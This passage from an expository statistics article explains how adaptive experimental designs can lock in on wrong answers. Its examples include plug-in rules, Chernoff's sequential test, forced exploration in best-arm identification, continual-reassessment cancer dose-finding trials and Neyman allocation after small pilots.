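Here M is the average information matrix of the measurements so far, and f(x) is the vector for which f(x)f(x)ᵀ is the information in one measurement at x. Both are calculated at the current estimate. The expression is large where a new measurement would most reduce the remaining uncertainty.

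Their theorem covers a wide class of models that includes the logistic curve and, with known normal noise, exponential decay. It assumes that the model is right and that the initial measurements can identify all the parameters, whatever their values. It also assumes the permitted settings and the possible parameter values lie in closed and bounded sets. Freise and colleagues call the limit on the parameters "somewhat disturbing" but indispensable for their results. In the decay example, that limit rules out an infinite rate and therefore the lock-in at time zero.

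Under these assumptions, the estimate converges to the true value with probability one, and the design approaches the locally optimal design for that value. If the true value is also in the interior of the permitted set and the model is smooth enough, the estimation errors have the usual normal distribution in large samples.

One step of the proof helps explain why rules based on the D-criterion rarely got stuck in the simulations by Fedorov and colleagues. With two parameters, once a small enough cluster of settings holds clearly more than half of the measurements, the next measurement must lie outside the cluster. With p parameters, the threshold is slightly more than 1/p of the measurements. This keeps the measurements from all gathering in one place, as they do under a best-estimate rule.

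Other proofs make different assumptions. In 1993 Probal Chaudhuri and Per Mykland studied experiments that begin with a fixed stage and then become adaptive. The fixed stage grows without limit but shrinks as a share of the whole experiment. A 2010 proof by Pronzato, summarised by Freise and colleagues, requires only a finite list of permitted settings and some conditions on the model. It covers least-squares estimates as well as yes/no responses.

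The guarantee is much weaker for best-estimate rules. In 1982 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins studied *iterated least squares*, in which the experimenter refits a straight line after each response and chooses the next input so that the fitted line hits a target. They proved that when inputs have upper and lower limits, the chosen inputs can, with positive probability, settle at the wrong limit forever. The straight-line runs that stayed stuck in the simulations by Fedorov and colleagues are examples of this failure.

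### What convergence says about thirty readings

Convergence theorems describe what happens as the number of measurements grows without limit. The decay example shows how little they guarantee before then. Suppose the chemist knows the rate is between 1/4 and 4, so the plug-in rule always takes readings between x = 1/4 and x = 4. If the true rate is 1, each reading is at least 4 percent efficient, so the total information grows without limit and the estimate converges.

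But the same argument guarantees only that thirty readings give at least as much information as 1.2 well-placed ones. With that minimum, the standard error is 0.50 when σ is 0.2, compared with 0.10 for thirty readings at the best time. If the rate could be as low as 1/8, a reading could come as late as x = 8, and it would take nearly 19,000 such readings to match a single good one. The estimate would still converge. The plug-in rule usually does far better than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't show by how much.

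Simulations are more useful for small experiments. In *Adaptive Control for Sequential Design*, Gautier and Pronzato (2000) criticize the plug-in rule for ignoring uncertainty about the current estimate and for planning every step as if no further update would follow. The ideal strategy would also consider how each measurement improves later choices, but it can be calculated only for extremely short experiments.

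They tested two approximations on a decay curve whose starting amount and rate were unknown, in 600 simulated experiments of four readings each. Averaging over the uncertainty lowered the mean squared error from 0.0247 to 0.0244. A strategy that also accounted for future learning lowered it to 0.0242, a total reduction of 2 percent. When each reading had to come later than the previous one, so that a late reading ruled out all earlier times, the total reduction was 4 percent.

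The differences were statistically significant but very small. But the setting favoured the plug-in rule. The true rates came from the same prior the strategies used, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, so the initial guess was seldom wrong by more than 40 percent. Gautier and Pronzato did not test a wrong prior.

### A testing rule that locks in

Lock-in can also occur when the experimenter only has to choose between a few possible answers. In 1959 Chernoff proposed a rule for deciding between two sides of a question when each side may contain several hypotheses. At each step the experimenter finds the hypothesis that best fits the data so far. Assuming that hypothesis is true, the experimenter then chooses the measurement that would best separate it from those on the other side. The experiment stops when the data favour one side strongly enough.

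Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a patient is infected. There are two strains, A and B, and two tests. The doctor can repeat either test, and the errors are independent. A broad test is positive 60 percent of the time for either strain and 40 percent of the time for a healthy patient. A specific test is positive 90 percent of the time for strain B and 10 percent of the time otherwise. The patient has strain B, so the specific test is far better, but the doctor doesn't know the patient has strain B.

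The doctor starts with one test of each kind. The broad test comes out positive and, by a one-in-ten chance, the specific test comes out negative. The probability of these two results is 0.54 under strain A, 0.36 if the patient is healthy, and 0.06 under strain B, so strain A becomes the leading guess. The specific test is positive 10 percent of the time both under strain A and in healthy patients. Only the broad test can distinguish strain A from good health, so the rule selects it.

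That test gives the same results for both strains on average, so each new result multiplies their likelihoods by the same factor, and strain A remains nine times as likely as strain B. Only the broad test can distinguish health from strain A, so the rule keeps selecting it even if "healthy" becomes the most likely diagnosis for a while, and the doctor never uses the specific test again.

The doctor will almost certainly reach the right conclusion about infection, but slowly. If the stopping rule requires odds of 1,000 to 1, the doctor will need about 85 more tests on average, whereas switching to the specific test would have reduced that to about five. If the treatment depends on the strain, the doctor will also choose the wrong treatment, because the leading hypothesis is still strain A.

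Chernoff's proof that the rule is efficient in the long run doesn't cover this example. As Nitinawarat, Atia and Veeravalli explain in *Controlled Sensing for Multihypothesis Testing* (2012), the proof assumes that every available measurement can distinguish every pair of hypotheses to some degree, but the broad test can't distinguish strain A from strain B. A 1960 extension of the rule to more than two hypotheses needed the same assumption, according to *Controlled Sensing for Sequential Multihypothesis Testing with Controlled Markovian Observations* (2013).

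In that extension, the experimenter wants to identify the exact hypothesis, so all the others count as rivals. When strain A leads, the rule must separate it from both strain B and health, and it uses the specific test about once every 23 tests. The doctor would eventually discover the mistake, but perhaps only after dozens of tests. Nitinawarat and colleagues warn that without Chernoff's assumption, the leading hypothesis may converge too slowly for the usual efficiency proof. They trace the problem to the rule's use of the leading hypothesis alone, since a hypothesis that barely leads has the same effect on the next measurement as one that leads by a million to one.

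Chernoff's rule had other small-sample problems. Meeter, Pirie and Blot (1968) worked through examples in *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria* and found that minor changes to his procedures improved the results.

### Forced exploration and its cost

The usual fix is to take some measurements that the current estimate does not recommend. Nitinawarat and colleagues do this on a fixed schedule. They choose a number *a* greater than 1, and after measurements 1, *a*, *a*², *a*³ and so on (rounded up), the experimenter picks the next measurement at random from all those available. Otherwise, the rule works as before. The number of random picks grows only with the logarithm of the total number of measurements. If *a* is 2, for example, there are ten in the first thousand.

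These few random choices make Chernoff's assumption unnecessary, and the average number of measurements is still the best possible in the limit of very small error rates. However, the guarantee against long delays is weaker. Under Chernoff's assumption, the chance that the leading hypothesis has not yet settled on the truth after *k* measurements falls exponentially with *k*. Nitinawarat and colleagues show only that, with forced exploration, this chance falls like an inverse power of *k*. Choosing *a* closer to 1 makes it fall faster but requires more random measurements.

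This can be slow. In the doctor's case, with *a* = 2, about seven of the first 85 tests are forced, and only three or four of those would be the specific test. Those few might overturn a nine-to-one lead for the wrong strain, since each positive result multiplies the odds for strain B by nine. A much larger early lead would last longer.

Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, use more forced exploration. An experimenter can sample from K options with unknown average results and wants to find the best one with as few samples as possible, while limiting the probability of error. They show that each option has an ideal share of the samples, which depends on the unknown averages. For three options that succeed 50, 10 and 2 percent of the time, the ideal shares are about 39, 42 and 19 percent.

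Garivier and Kaufmann's method, Track-and-Stop, calculates the ideal shares from the current estimates and samples whichever option is furthest behind its share. They call such plug-in estimates "always hazardous" because of the risk of lock-in, so they add a minimum number of samples for each option. After t samples, if any option has had fewer than √t − K/2, the experimenter must sample the one with the fewest.

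With four options, the minimum is 8 samples each after 100 total samples and 98 each after 10,000. It therefore accounts for up to 32 percent of the first 100 samples but only 4 percent of the first 10,000. It often changes nothing, because the ideal shares already exceed it. In the example with three options, even the worst option should get about 19 of the first 100 samples, which is more than the minimum of 8.5.

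Garivier and Kaufmann report that the forced samples are "rarely useful" but sometimes necessary. If the second- and third-best options are equally good, an experiment without forced samples has a positive probability of never stopping.

Later papers disagree about how well Track-and-Stop performs in practice. *On Elimination Strategies for Bandit Fixed-Confidence Identification* (2022) calls forced exploration one of the main causes of the method's "poor empirical performance", while *Optimal Best-Arm Identification under Fixed Confidence with Multiple Optima* (2025) describes its empirical performance as strong. The 2022 paper describes an alternative without a fixed sampling minimum. It adds a bonus to the estimated information from each option, based on how uncertain that option still is, so that poorly known options are sampled without being forced. Another method, described in *Cost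 Aware Best Arm Identification* (2024), calculates the sampling shares from upper confidence bounds on the averages instead of the averages themselves.

All these results measure how many samples a method uses. For a chemist with plenty of material, a forced measurement is just one more reading, but in a clinical trial it means giving a patient a dose or treatment that the data so far suggest is worse than another.

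## Cancer dose-finding trials that settle on the wrong dose

A phase I trial is usually the first test of a new drug in people. For most diseases, the volunteers are healthy and start on very low doses. But many cancer drugs damage healthy cells as well as tumours, and researchers expect a harmless dose to be ineffective. They therefore test these drugs on patients and accept some severe side effects.

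Cancer dose-finding trials aim to find the *maximum tolerated dose*, or MTD. O'Quigley and Conaway (2010), in *Continual Reassessment and Related Dose-Finding Designs*, define it as the dose on a fixed list whose probability of causing a *dose-limiting toxicity* is closest to a chosen target. A dose-limiting toxicity (from here on, a toxicity) is a side effect so severe that doctors will accept it in only a minority of patients. Common targets are 20, 25 and 33 percent. The list usually has four to ten doses, and most trials have only 10 to 40 patients.

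### How the continual reassessment method works

In 1990 John O'Quigley, Margaret Pepe and Lloyd Fisher proposed the *continual reassessment method* (CRM). Before the trial, the researchers write down a guess φₖ for the toxicity rate at each dose k. They then assume that the true rate at dose k is

φₖ^θ

where θ is a single unknown number. If θ is 1, the guesses are right. A larger θ lowers the whole curve and a smaller one raises it. The researchers also choose a prior for θ, and update it by Bayes' rule after each patient or small group. The next group gets the dose whose estimated rate is closest to the target, and the final recommendation is the dose that one more group would have received.

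Suppose the target is 30 percent and the guesses for six doses are 5, 11, 22, 40, 60 and 78 percent. The table shows how the estimated rates (in percent) and the next dose depend on θ.

| Estimated θ | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 | Dose 5 | Dose 6 | Next dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 17 | 27 | 40 | 58 | 74 | 86 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 11 | 22 | 40 | 60 | 78 | 3 |
| 1.3 | 2 | 6 | 14 | 30 | 51 | 72 | 4 |

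The CRM is a best-estimate rule, and O'Quigley and Conaway defend it because it gives each patient the best treatment that current knowledge allows. Cheung (2010), in *Stochastic Approximation and Modern Model-Based Designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials*, points out that designs that maximise information instead can raise the dose straight after a toxicity, which makes them unsuitable for human trials. Cheung calls a design *coherent* if it never does this and never lowers the dose straight after a patient has had no toxicity.

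Researchers often add safety limits, such as a ban on skipping untested doses. *Approximate Dynamic Programming and Its Applications* (Bartroff and Lai, 2010) describes phase I cancer designs as "an ad hoc attempt" to reconcile finding the maximum tolerated dose with protecting patients.

### How one early toxicity can trap a trial

Cheung gives an example in which a trial gets stuck on the wrong dose after four patients. The target toxicity rate is 20 percent, and the researchers treat patients in pairs. They assume only that toxicity rises with dose, so they estimate the rate at each dose from the patients who received it. They adjust these estimates only if a higher dose appears safer than a lower one.

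The first pair gets dose 1, and neither patient has a toxicity. The second pair gets dose 2, and one patient does. The estimates are now 0 percent at dose 1 and 50 percent at dose 2. Since 0 percent is closer to the 20 percent target, the third pair gets dose 1.

From then on, good results at dose 1 cannot bring the trial back to dose 2. Even if the next hundred patients have no toxicities, the estimates remain 0 and 50 percent, because none of them receives dose 2. If one patient in ten at dose 1 has a toxicity, the estimate for that dose moves closer to the target, and staying there looks more justified.

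Suppose dose 2 is the true MTD, with a toxicity rate of exactly 20 percent. The probability that at least one of the first two patients at that dose has a toxicity is 1 − 0.8², or 36 percent, so the trial has at least that chance of staying at dose 1. Groups of three reduce this risk, because one toxicity then gives an estimate of 33 percent, which is closer to the target than 0, and the trial stays at dose 2. Two toxicities in the first group would still keep the trial at dose 1, but the probability of that is only 10 percent.

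Cheung calls this kind of lock-in *rigidity*. A design is rigid if, however wide a range of toxicity rates we allow around the rate at the MTD and however many patients the design has treated, there is still a positive probability that the next dose's rate falls outside that range. Cheung finds the example somewhat counterintuitive, because statisticians adopted estimates with so few assumptions to avoid the bias of a wrong curve. But with those estimates, good results at dose 1 can't lower the estimated toxicity rate at dose 2. Under the CRM, a long run of patients without toxicities at dose 1 raises θ, which lowers the estimated rate at every dose.

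Oron, Azriel and Hoff (2009), in *Convergence of Nonparametric Long-Memory Dose-Finding Designs*, analyse another solution, the *interval design*. It compares the observed toxicity rate at the current dose with a fixed interval around the target. The dose goes up if the rate is below the interval, goes down if it is above, and stays the same if it is inside. With an interval of 10 to 30 percent, the trial in Cheung's example would also return to dose 1 after the early toxicity. But another pair of patients without toxicities at dose 1 would send the trial back up to dose 2, regardless of earlier results at dose 2. If the next pair at dose 2 had no toxicities, the rate at that dose would be one in four and the trial would stay there.

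Oron and colleagues prove that an interval design settles on the MTD with probability one if the MTD is the only dose whose true toxicity rate lies inside the interval. If several doses have rates inside the interval, the design may settle on any of them. If no dose does, the design eventually alternates between the two doses whose rates lie just below and just above the interval.

### The CRM can settle on the wrong dose too

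In the six-dose example with a target of 30 percent, the true rate might be 22 percent at dose 3 and 30 percent at dose 4, which makes dose 4 the right choice. But if most of the trial's data come from dose 3, the observed rate there will be about 22 percent, and the estimate of θ will be about 1. The model then predicts 40 percent at dose 4. Since 22 is closer to 30 than 40 is, the trial stays at dose 3, and further patients there only confirm the 22 percent. The cause is misspecification, because no value of θ gives both true rates.

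The error in this case is small. The *indifference interval*, written p ± δ, shows how large such errors can be in the long run. It is a range around the target toxicity rate p, and the design eventually gives only doses whose true toxicity rates fall inside it. For the six guesses above, the interval runs from about 17 to 43 percent. Cheung notes that researchers can calibrate the CRM to make δ as small as they like, but that a small δ limits errors only in the long run and doesn't guarantee good results in a small trial.

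The known proof that the CRM will find the MTD itself has a stricter requirement, that the model must identify the correct MTD no matter which dose's true toxicity rate θ is chosen to match. Oron and colleagues generated 2,500 random toxicity curves for five doses and another 2,500 for ten, with a target toxicity rate of 30 percent. The condition held for 1.7 percent of the five-dose curves and 0.8 percent of the ten-dose curves. An interval design with limits of 25 and 35 percent was certain to find the MTD for 54 and 42 percent, respectively.

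The impossibility result of Azriel and colleagues applies not only to rules that always give the estimated MTD but, according to the 2011 version of their paper, to any design that concentrates on one dose from some point on. Two curves that differ only at dose 4 show why. The toxicity rate at dose 3 is 22 percent on both curves, while the rate at dose 4 is 30 percent on the first and 45 percent on the second. With a target of 30 percent, the MTD is dose 4 on the first curve and dose 3 on the second.

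Suppose a design always settles on dose 3 when the second curve is true. It then stops giving dose 4 after a limited number of patients. Those patients' results could also have occurred under the first curve, and results at dose 3 are equally likely under both. So the same history has a positive probability when the first curve is true, and would then leave the trial at the wrong dose permanently. The 2010 version of the paper allows an exception if Azriel and colleagues' "very strong parametric assumptions" hold, since a model with few parameters can rule out one of the two curves in advance.

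### What went wrong in real trials

Oron and Hoff (2012), in *Small-Sample Behavior of Novel Phase I Cancer Trial Designs*, reconstructed several published CRM trials. In the first, published in 2004, Mathew and colleagues tested imatinib and docetaxel on men with prostate cancer. The target toxicity rate was 30 percent. The six weekly dose levels ranged from 20 to 45 milligrams per square metre of body surface, and their guessed toxicity rates were 7, 16, 30, 40, 46 and 53 percent.

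The trial began at 30 milligrams. None of the first six patients had a toxicity, and the next group got 45 milligrams, three levels higher. This jump could happen easily because the guessed curve is shallow. With an estimate of just 2 for θ, the formula gives a toxicity rate of 28 percent at 45 milligrams. Three of the four patients treated at that dose had toxicities. The researchers cut the group short and went down to 35 milligrams, where five of six patients had toxicities, and then back to 30, where three of six new patients did. In total, 11 of the 22 patients had toxicities.

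This trial overshot but quickly corrected itself, and a ban on skipping doses would have prevented the jump. Separately, the researchers recommended 30 milligrams at the end of the trial, although Oron and Hoff calculate that the CRM selected 25 milligrams, a dose no patient had received. By their calculation, the model's estimated toxicity rate was 43 percent at 30 milligrams and 28 percent at 25 milligrams. The researchers' choice had some basis, since three of the 12 patients treated at 30 milligrams, or 25 percent, had toxicities.

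In 2008, Beat Neuenschwander, Michael Branson and Thomas Gsponer described another trial. It had 15 doses and started at 1 milligram, and the guessed curve put the MTD at 50 milligrams, the tenth dose. Sixteen patients received between 1 and 10 milligrams without a toxicity. The researchers then skipped to 25 milligrams, the seventh dose. Both patients who received that dose had toxicities, yet the CRM recommended going up to 40 milligrams.

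*Impact of model complexity on adaptive dose-finding methods* (Iasonos and Wages, 2020) gives the guessed curve and the successive estimates. The guessed toxicity rates were 5 percent at 25 milligrams, 17 percent at 40 and 30 percent at 50. The two toxicities changed θ a great deal, raising the estimated rate at 50 milligrams from 5 to 47 percent. But a single parameter can't change the order or general shape of the guesses. When θ is set to give 47 percent at 50 milligrams, the formula gives 33 percent at 40 milligrams and only 15 percent at 25, where two out of two patients had just had toxicities.

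The researchers stopped the trial and replaced the model with a two-parameter logistic curve and a rule that penalised overdosing more heavily. The new design recommended 20 milligrams. Two of the nine patients who received that dose had toxicities, and it became the recommended dose. The original model failed because of its prior curve, and would have put the next patients in greater danger rather than staying at 25 milligrams.

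Iasonos and Wages blame the choice of curve, not the CRM itself. They replayed the trial with a curve that puts the MTD at the starting dose. In the replay, everyone who received 25 milligrams had a toxicity and nobody on a lower dose did. The new curve solved only part of the problem. The dose now went down after each toxicity, but after 18 patients the recommended dose was 25 milligrams, where all four patients had had toxicities.

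The closest case to lock-in comes from outside cancer research. Oron and Hoff describe a French trial in children that targeted a 10 percent rate of treatment failure. They number the doses so that failure is more likely at higher numbers. The first patient got dose 3, and the treatment failed. The CRM then moved down to dose 1 and stayed there for the rest of the trial, although treatment failed in none of the ten patients who got that dose. It would have moved up only after 14 successes.

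The guessed failure rate at dose 1 was one in a thousand, so each success was almost exactly what the model predicted and added very little information. Oron and Hoff calculate that with a guess of one in a hundred, eight successes would have been enough to move the trial off dose 1. With the original guess, more successes would eventually have done the same, but the trial ended first.

Such cases may be rare. Iasonos and Wages summarise a 2014 review of 53 trials that used the CRM or a related method. The review identified three as problematic, including the two cancer trials above. But all its examples involve toxicities at doses that were too high. A trial that settles on too low a dose has few toxicities and a steady recommendation, so a reviewer would have little reason to single it out.

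### Similar averages, very different trials

Researchers can detect such errors in simulations, where they know the true MTD. Oron and Hoff compared the CRM with an interval design and an *up-and-down* design, which responds only to the latest results. With patients in pairs, the up-and-down design raises the dose if neither patient has a toxicity and lowers it otherwise. The two moves are equally likely at a dose where each patient has about a 29 percent chance of toxicity, since a pair then has an even chance of no toxicity. At the end, a separate calculation estimates the MTD from all the data.

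In the first set of simulations, Oron and Hoff ran 1,000 trials for each of six toxicity curves. Each trial had 32 patients and six doses, with a target toxicity rate of 30 percent. Averaged over the curves, the CRM found the MTD in 52 percent of trials, and the other two designs each found it in 54 percent. Depending on the curve, the CRM's rate ranged from 29 to 68 percent and the up-and-down design's from 45 to 63 percent.

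Individual CRM trials varied widely around these averages. On one favourable curve, the most common result was for 11 of the last 15 pairs to receive the true MTD, but in 14 percent of trials at most two of those pairs did. On another curve, every trial started at the true MTD, but a fifth of them moved off it immediately and never returned.

To find the cause, Oron and Hoff fixed a set of 32 simulated patients, each with a threshold dose above which a toxicity would occur. They then ran the same patients through the trial 1,000 times in random order. The number of pairs treated at the MTD varied almost as much as before, so the variation came mainly from the order in which patients arrived. A few sensitive patients at the start can push the dose down, and later patients then provide data about the lower dose.

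A second set of simulations used 2,000 random curves for seven doses. Each trial had 25 patients, treated one at a time, and the up-and-down design raised the dose only after two patients in a row without a toxicity. All figures are percentages of trials.

| Outcome | CRM | Interval design | Up-and-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the MTD | 53 | 51 | 51 |
| At least half the patients received the MTD | 43 | 40 | 12 |
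| Fewer patients received the MTD than if all doses had equal numbers | 29 | 29 | 14 |
| More than nine toxicities | 5 | 10 | 3 |

The continual reassessment method (CRM) treats more patients at the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) on average, which is one of the main arguments for using it, but it also has twice as many trials in which very few patients receive that dose. The interval design avoids getting permanently stuck on a wrong dose, but it has a different ethical problem. In 87 percent of its trials, it raised the dose immediately after a patient had a toxicity or lowered it immediately after a patient had none.

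Oron and Hoff also tested whether a steady recommendation means the trial has found the MTD. They counted a CRM trial as settled once five consecutive pairs received the same dose. In the six-dose simulations, about half the trials settled within eight pairs and 80 to 90 percent within twelve. Trials that settled early were no more likely to have settled on the MTD, and if anything less likely.

The prior also had a large effect. When dose 6 was the MTD, the CRM found it in 41 percent of trials with a commonly recommended prior, and in 7 percent with a prior that favoured lower doses.

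Oron and Hoff have no proof that these designs must vary so much, and they excluded random curves on which two doses were almost equally good. Iasonos and Wages, who defend the CRM, cite a 2013 comparison over 18 curves in which its average accuracy was 0.595, compared with 0.655 for the benchmark, a hypothetical trial that reveals how each patient would have responded to every dose. Much of the error therefore comes from having so few patients, which no rule for choosing doses can change. Iasonos and Wages also cite a 2017 study in which the CRM did better than interval designs over a wide range of curves.

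### One parameter or two

Statisticians disagree about whether a more flexible curve makes these failures less likely. Neuenschwander, Branson and Gsponer recommend a realistic model such as their two-parameter logistic curve. They report that it performed about as well as the CRM in simulations and avoided some of the difficulties in their trial. *Informing the Borrowing Process for Dose-Finding Trials* (2025) describes the two-parameter Bayesian model as the predominant method in recent literature.

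Supporters of the one-parameter CRM object that the second parameter makes a trial more likely to get stuck at one dose. Iasonos and Wages give an example from the NeuSTART trial, which had a target toxicity rate of 10 percent. None of three patients had a toxicity at dose 1, and one of three did at dose 2. Cheung proved in a 2011 book that a two-parameter model would recommend dose 1 from then on, whatever happened there. Much as in the four-patient example, two parameters can match the rates at two doses separately, so results at dose 1 no longer do much to correct the estimate at dose 2.

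Iasonos, Wages and colleagues (2016), in *Dimension of model parameter space and operating characteristics in adaptive dose-finding studies*, report that extra parameters usually make matters worse, with problems including erratic behaviour and "getting stuck at the wrong level". They say the two-parameter model does worse even when it generated the data. They also prove that, when a trial keeps choosing doses from its own estimates, the determinant of the Fisher information matrix for the two-parameter logistic model converges to zero instead of growing without limit, so the parameter estimates are inconsistent. They add that the trial might still find the maximum tolerated dose (MTD), but that nobody has shown how to prove it.

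The second parameter can also make the recommended dose jump suddenly. *Dose-escalation designs in oncology* (2008) describes a two-parameter trial in which the first patient had a toxicity at the lowest of six doses, and the model recommended the highest dose next. Such behaviour is uncommon, according to the paper.

Oron and Hoff's simulations support part of the objection. On two test curves, 45 and 42 percent of two-parameter trials had given the same dose five times in a row by the tenth patient, compared with 33 and 32 percent of one-parameter trials. But the number of patients who received the MTD varied by about the same amount under both models.

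The two camps worry about different failures, and both depend on how strongly the model links the doses. With one parameter, data at one dose strongly affect the estimates at all the others. This helps a trial recover from an unlucky toxicity at a higher dose, but it also allowed a trial with a bad prior curve to recommend 40 milligrams after two toxicities at 25. A second parameter weakens the link between doses, which makes such a recommendation less likely but also makes it harder to recover from an unlucky toxicity.

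### Calibration, randomisation and checks before the trial

Those who keep the one-parameter model rely on calibration. Shing Lee and Cheung developed an algorithm for choosing a guessed curve that gives a desired indifference interval. Iasonos and Wages recommend either using it or starting with a simple escalation scheme and keeping to it until at least one patient has had a toxicity and one has not. Oron and Hoff reply that the first toxicity comes too early for such a start to prevent the problems they found. When they recalibrated a poor four-dose CRM, its success rate rose by two percentage points.

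Calibration matters more when patients take two drugs, because researchers may not know which of two combinations is more toxic. One version of the CRM therefore considers several possible orderings of the combinations by toxicity. *Design specification of Partial Ordering Continual Reassessment Method based on consistency conditions* (2024) proves that if researchers follow the usual recommendations for choosing these orderings, the method can fail to find the MTD reliably even with unlimited patients. The paper derives conditions that prevent this and shows that they also improve results in small trials.

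Azriel and colleagues proposed a design with forced exploration. It usually gives the estimated MTD but sometimes, at random, gives the dose on the other side of the target instead. The probability of this random choice falls as the trial grows, and the probability of giving the true MTD then approaches one. Oron and Hoff tested the design and found that it did not reduce the variation between trials. The random choices are too rare in a small trial to have much effect. If their probability were exactly 1/n for the nth patient, for instance, patients 11 to 30 would include only about one on average.

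Oron and Hoff prefer up-and-down designs for trials of 10 to 40 patients. They suggest estimating the target dose on a continuous scale instead of picking one from a list. If a list is necessary, they advise at least five or six patients per dose. With about 20 patients and six or more doses, they don't expect any design to find the maximum tolerated dose more than half the time.

Researchers can test any design for rigidity before treating anyone by entering imaginary patients without toxicities and checking whether the dose keeps rising. The documentation of crmPack, a software package for planning these trials, shows this test on a two-parameter design with 11 doses from 1 to 100 milligrams. In the first version of the design, the dose stopped rising at 25 milligrams because a safety rule limited increases above 20 milligrams to 33 percent, and the next dose on the list, 40 milligrams,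 was 60 percent higher.

After a change to that rule, the design got stuck at 50 milligrams. Thirteen hypothetical patients had had no toxicities, yet the model still gave an 80 percent probability that the toxicity rate at 80 milligrams was above 35 percent. A less informative prior solved this. Reaching the top dose still took 21 patients, but the trial was due to stop at 20, so the final version allowed 40. None of these faults depended on an unlucky result in a patient. However, the check follows each path only as far as the first toxicities, so it would miss a problem like the one in NeuSTART, which begins with a toxicity.

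Statisticians continue to propose designs with stronger guarantees. *Dose-finding design based on level set estimation* (2025) adapts a method for finding where an unknown function crosses a threshold, and proves that a convergence guarantee for that method also holds for toxicity probabilities.

In *Current issues in dose-finding designs*, Thall, Garrett-Mayer and colleagues (2024) question the goal of choosing a dose by toxicity alone. Both the CRM and the 3+3 method, an older scheme that treats patients in threes, ignore whether the drug works. With a target toxicity rate of 30 percent, the CRM ranks a dose that harms 40 percent of patients above one that harms 1 percent, because 40 is closer to the target. That makes sense only if higher doses work better, but with many newer cancer drugs, raising the dose past a certain point adds no benefit.

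In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration launched Project Optimus to change how companies choose cancer drug doses, and its 2023 draft guidance encourages randomised comparisons between doses. Thall and colleagues consider randomisation ethical when there is no medical reason to expect benefit and toxicity to rise with dose. Randomisation also keeps assigning patients to more than one dose, so a trial can keep collecting data on a dose that might be the right one even after two or three early toxicities. But in 2024 Thall and colleagues reported that most dose-finding trials still used conventional designs.

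## Dividing patients between treatments after a small pilot

Researchers who compare two treatments by randomisation usually give each to half the patients. In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman showed that the split that gives the most precise comparison depends on how much outcomes vary under each treatment, which researchers often don't know until they have run the experiment.

### Neyman allocation

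Suppose N patients take part, and a share p of them gets the new treatment while the rest get the old one. The outcomes have standard deviation σ₁ under the new treatment and σ₀ under the old. The estimated effect is the difference between the two group averages, and its variance is

(1/N) × [ σ₁²/p + σ₀²/(1−p) ]

Moving patients into one group makes its average more precise and the other average less precise. At the best p, a small move changes both terms by the same amount, so σ₁²/p² equals σ₀²/(1−p)², which gives

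p = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₀)

This is *Neyman allocation*. Each group gets patients in proportion to its standard deviation, and the variance falls to its minimum, (σ₁ + σ₀)²/N.

Suppose the standard deviation is 2 under the new treatment and 1 under the old. Two-thirds of the patients should then get the new treatment. With 300 patients, the variance of the estimated difference in means is 4/200 + 1/100, or 0.030. An equal split gives 0.033, so it is 90 percent efficient.

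Researchers who don't know the standard deviations can use a plug-in rule, which means estimating them in a pilot and then treating the estimates as if they were true. If the pilot gets the ratio backwards, 100 patients get the new treatment and 200 get the old one. The variance is then 0.045, so the trial is only as precise as one with 200 optimally divided patients. An equal split would have been as precise as 270.

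A pilot doesn't have to be very accurate to help. If its estimate of σ₁/σ₀ is wrong by a factor z, the variance is

(1/N) × [ σ₁² + σ₀² + σ₁σ₀(z + 1/z) ]

Researchers who estimated the ratio as 1 would split patients equally. The plug-in split is therefore better than an equal one whenever the pilot's estimate is closer to the true ratio, in proportional terms, than 1 is. In the example, this is true of any estimate between 1 and 4. But if the standard deviations are equal, any error in the estimate makes the plug-in split worse than an equal one.

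The table shows how often a pilot misses this range when outcomes follow a normal distribution and the true ratio is 2. The last column gives the average variance in the main trial, multiplied by N. This value would be 9 with the ideal split and 10 with an equal split.

| Pilot patients per treatment | Chance of a split worse than equal | Average variance × N |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% | 11.3 |
| 5 | 21% | 9.7 |
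| 10 | 5% | 9.3 |

After a pilot with three patients per treatment, researchers would do better on average to ignore its results when dividing later patients between the treatments, even though one treatment's outcomes vary twice as much as the other's.

### When an equal split is better

In *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, Cai and Rafi (2022) worked out when the plug-in split does worse on average than an equal split. The equal split is better whenever the true ratio of standard deviations lies between 1/c and c, where c depends on the size of the pilot. With normally distributed outcomes and a pilot of 20 patients in total, that range is 0.70 to 1.43.

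The range is wider when outcomes have heavy tails, meaning that a few extreme values account for much of the variation. A small pilot will probably either miss those values or include one and make them seem more common than they are. The last two columns of the table show how much the plug-in split increases the mean squared error when the two standard deviations are equal.

| Outcomes | Ratios at which an equal split is better (pilot of 50) | Extra error, pilot of 20 | Extra error, pilot of 50 |
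|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.81 to 1.23 | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| Skewed (chi-squared) | 0.64 to 1.61 | 17% | 6.4% |
| Very heavy-tailed (Pareto) | 0.50 to 2.15 | 26% | 13% |

Neyman allocation can at most halve the variance compared with an equal split, and it comes close to that only when outcomes under one treatment hardly vary. Cai and Rafi prove that the loss from a badly estimated split can be arbitrarily large, although they call this worst case pessimistic. For normal outcomes, they prefer the plug-in split even with a pilot of 20, because a loss of about 3 percent is small compared with a possible gain of 50 percent. But the gain is rarely that large. Even when one standard deviation is three times the other, knowing both exactly reduces the variance by only 20 percent.

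Cai and Rafi examined the first ten completed experiments in an economics trial registry to see which ratios occur in practice. One tested meetings for parents at French schools. Of the 19 outcomes measured for individual students, all except absenteeism (0.73) had ratios between 0.89 and 1.05. Eight of the other nine experiments were similar.

The exception was a study of a savings account in the Philippines. Over twelve months, the change in savings had a standard deviation 3.13 times as large among people offered the account as among people who only heard a marketing message. A handful of savers produced most of the variation, so Neyman allocation is less attractive here than the large ratio makes it look. Cai and Rafi estimate that, in this experiment of 1,777 people in total, the plug-in split would have needed a pilot of about 475 people to do better than an equal split.

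According to Cai and Rafi, Matthew Blackwell and colleagues argued in 2022 that the method can work well even with small pilots, but the 2022 simulations used only normally distributed outcomes.

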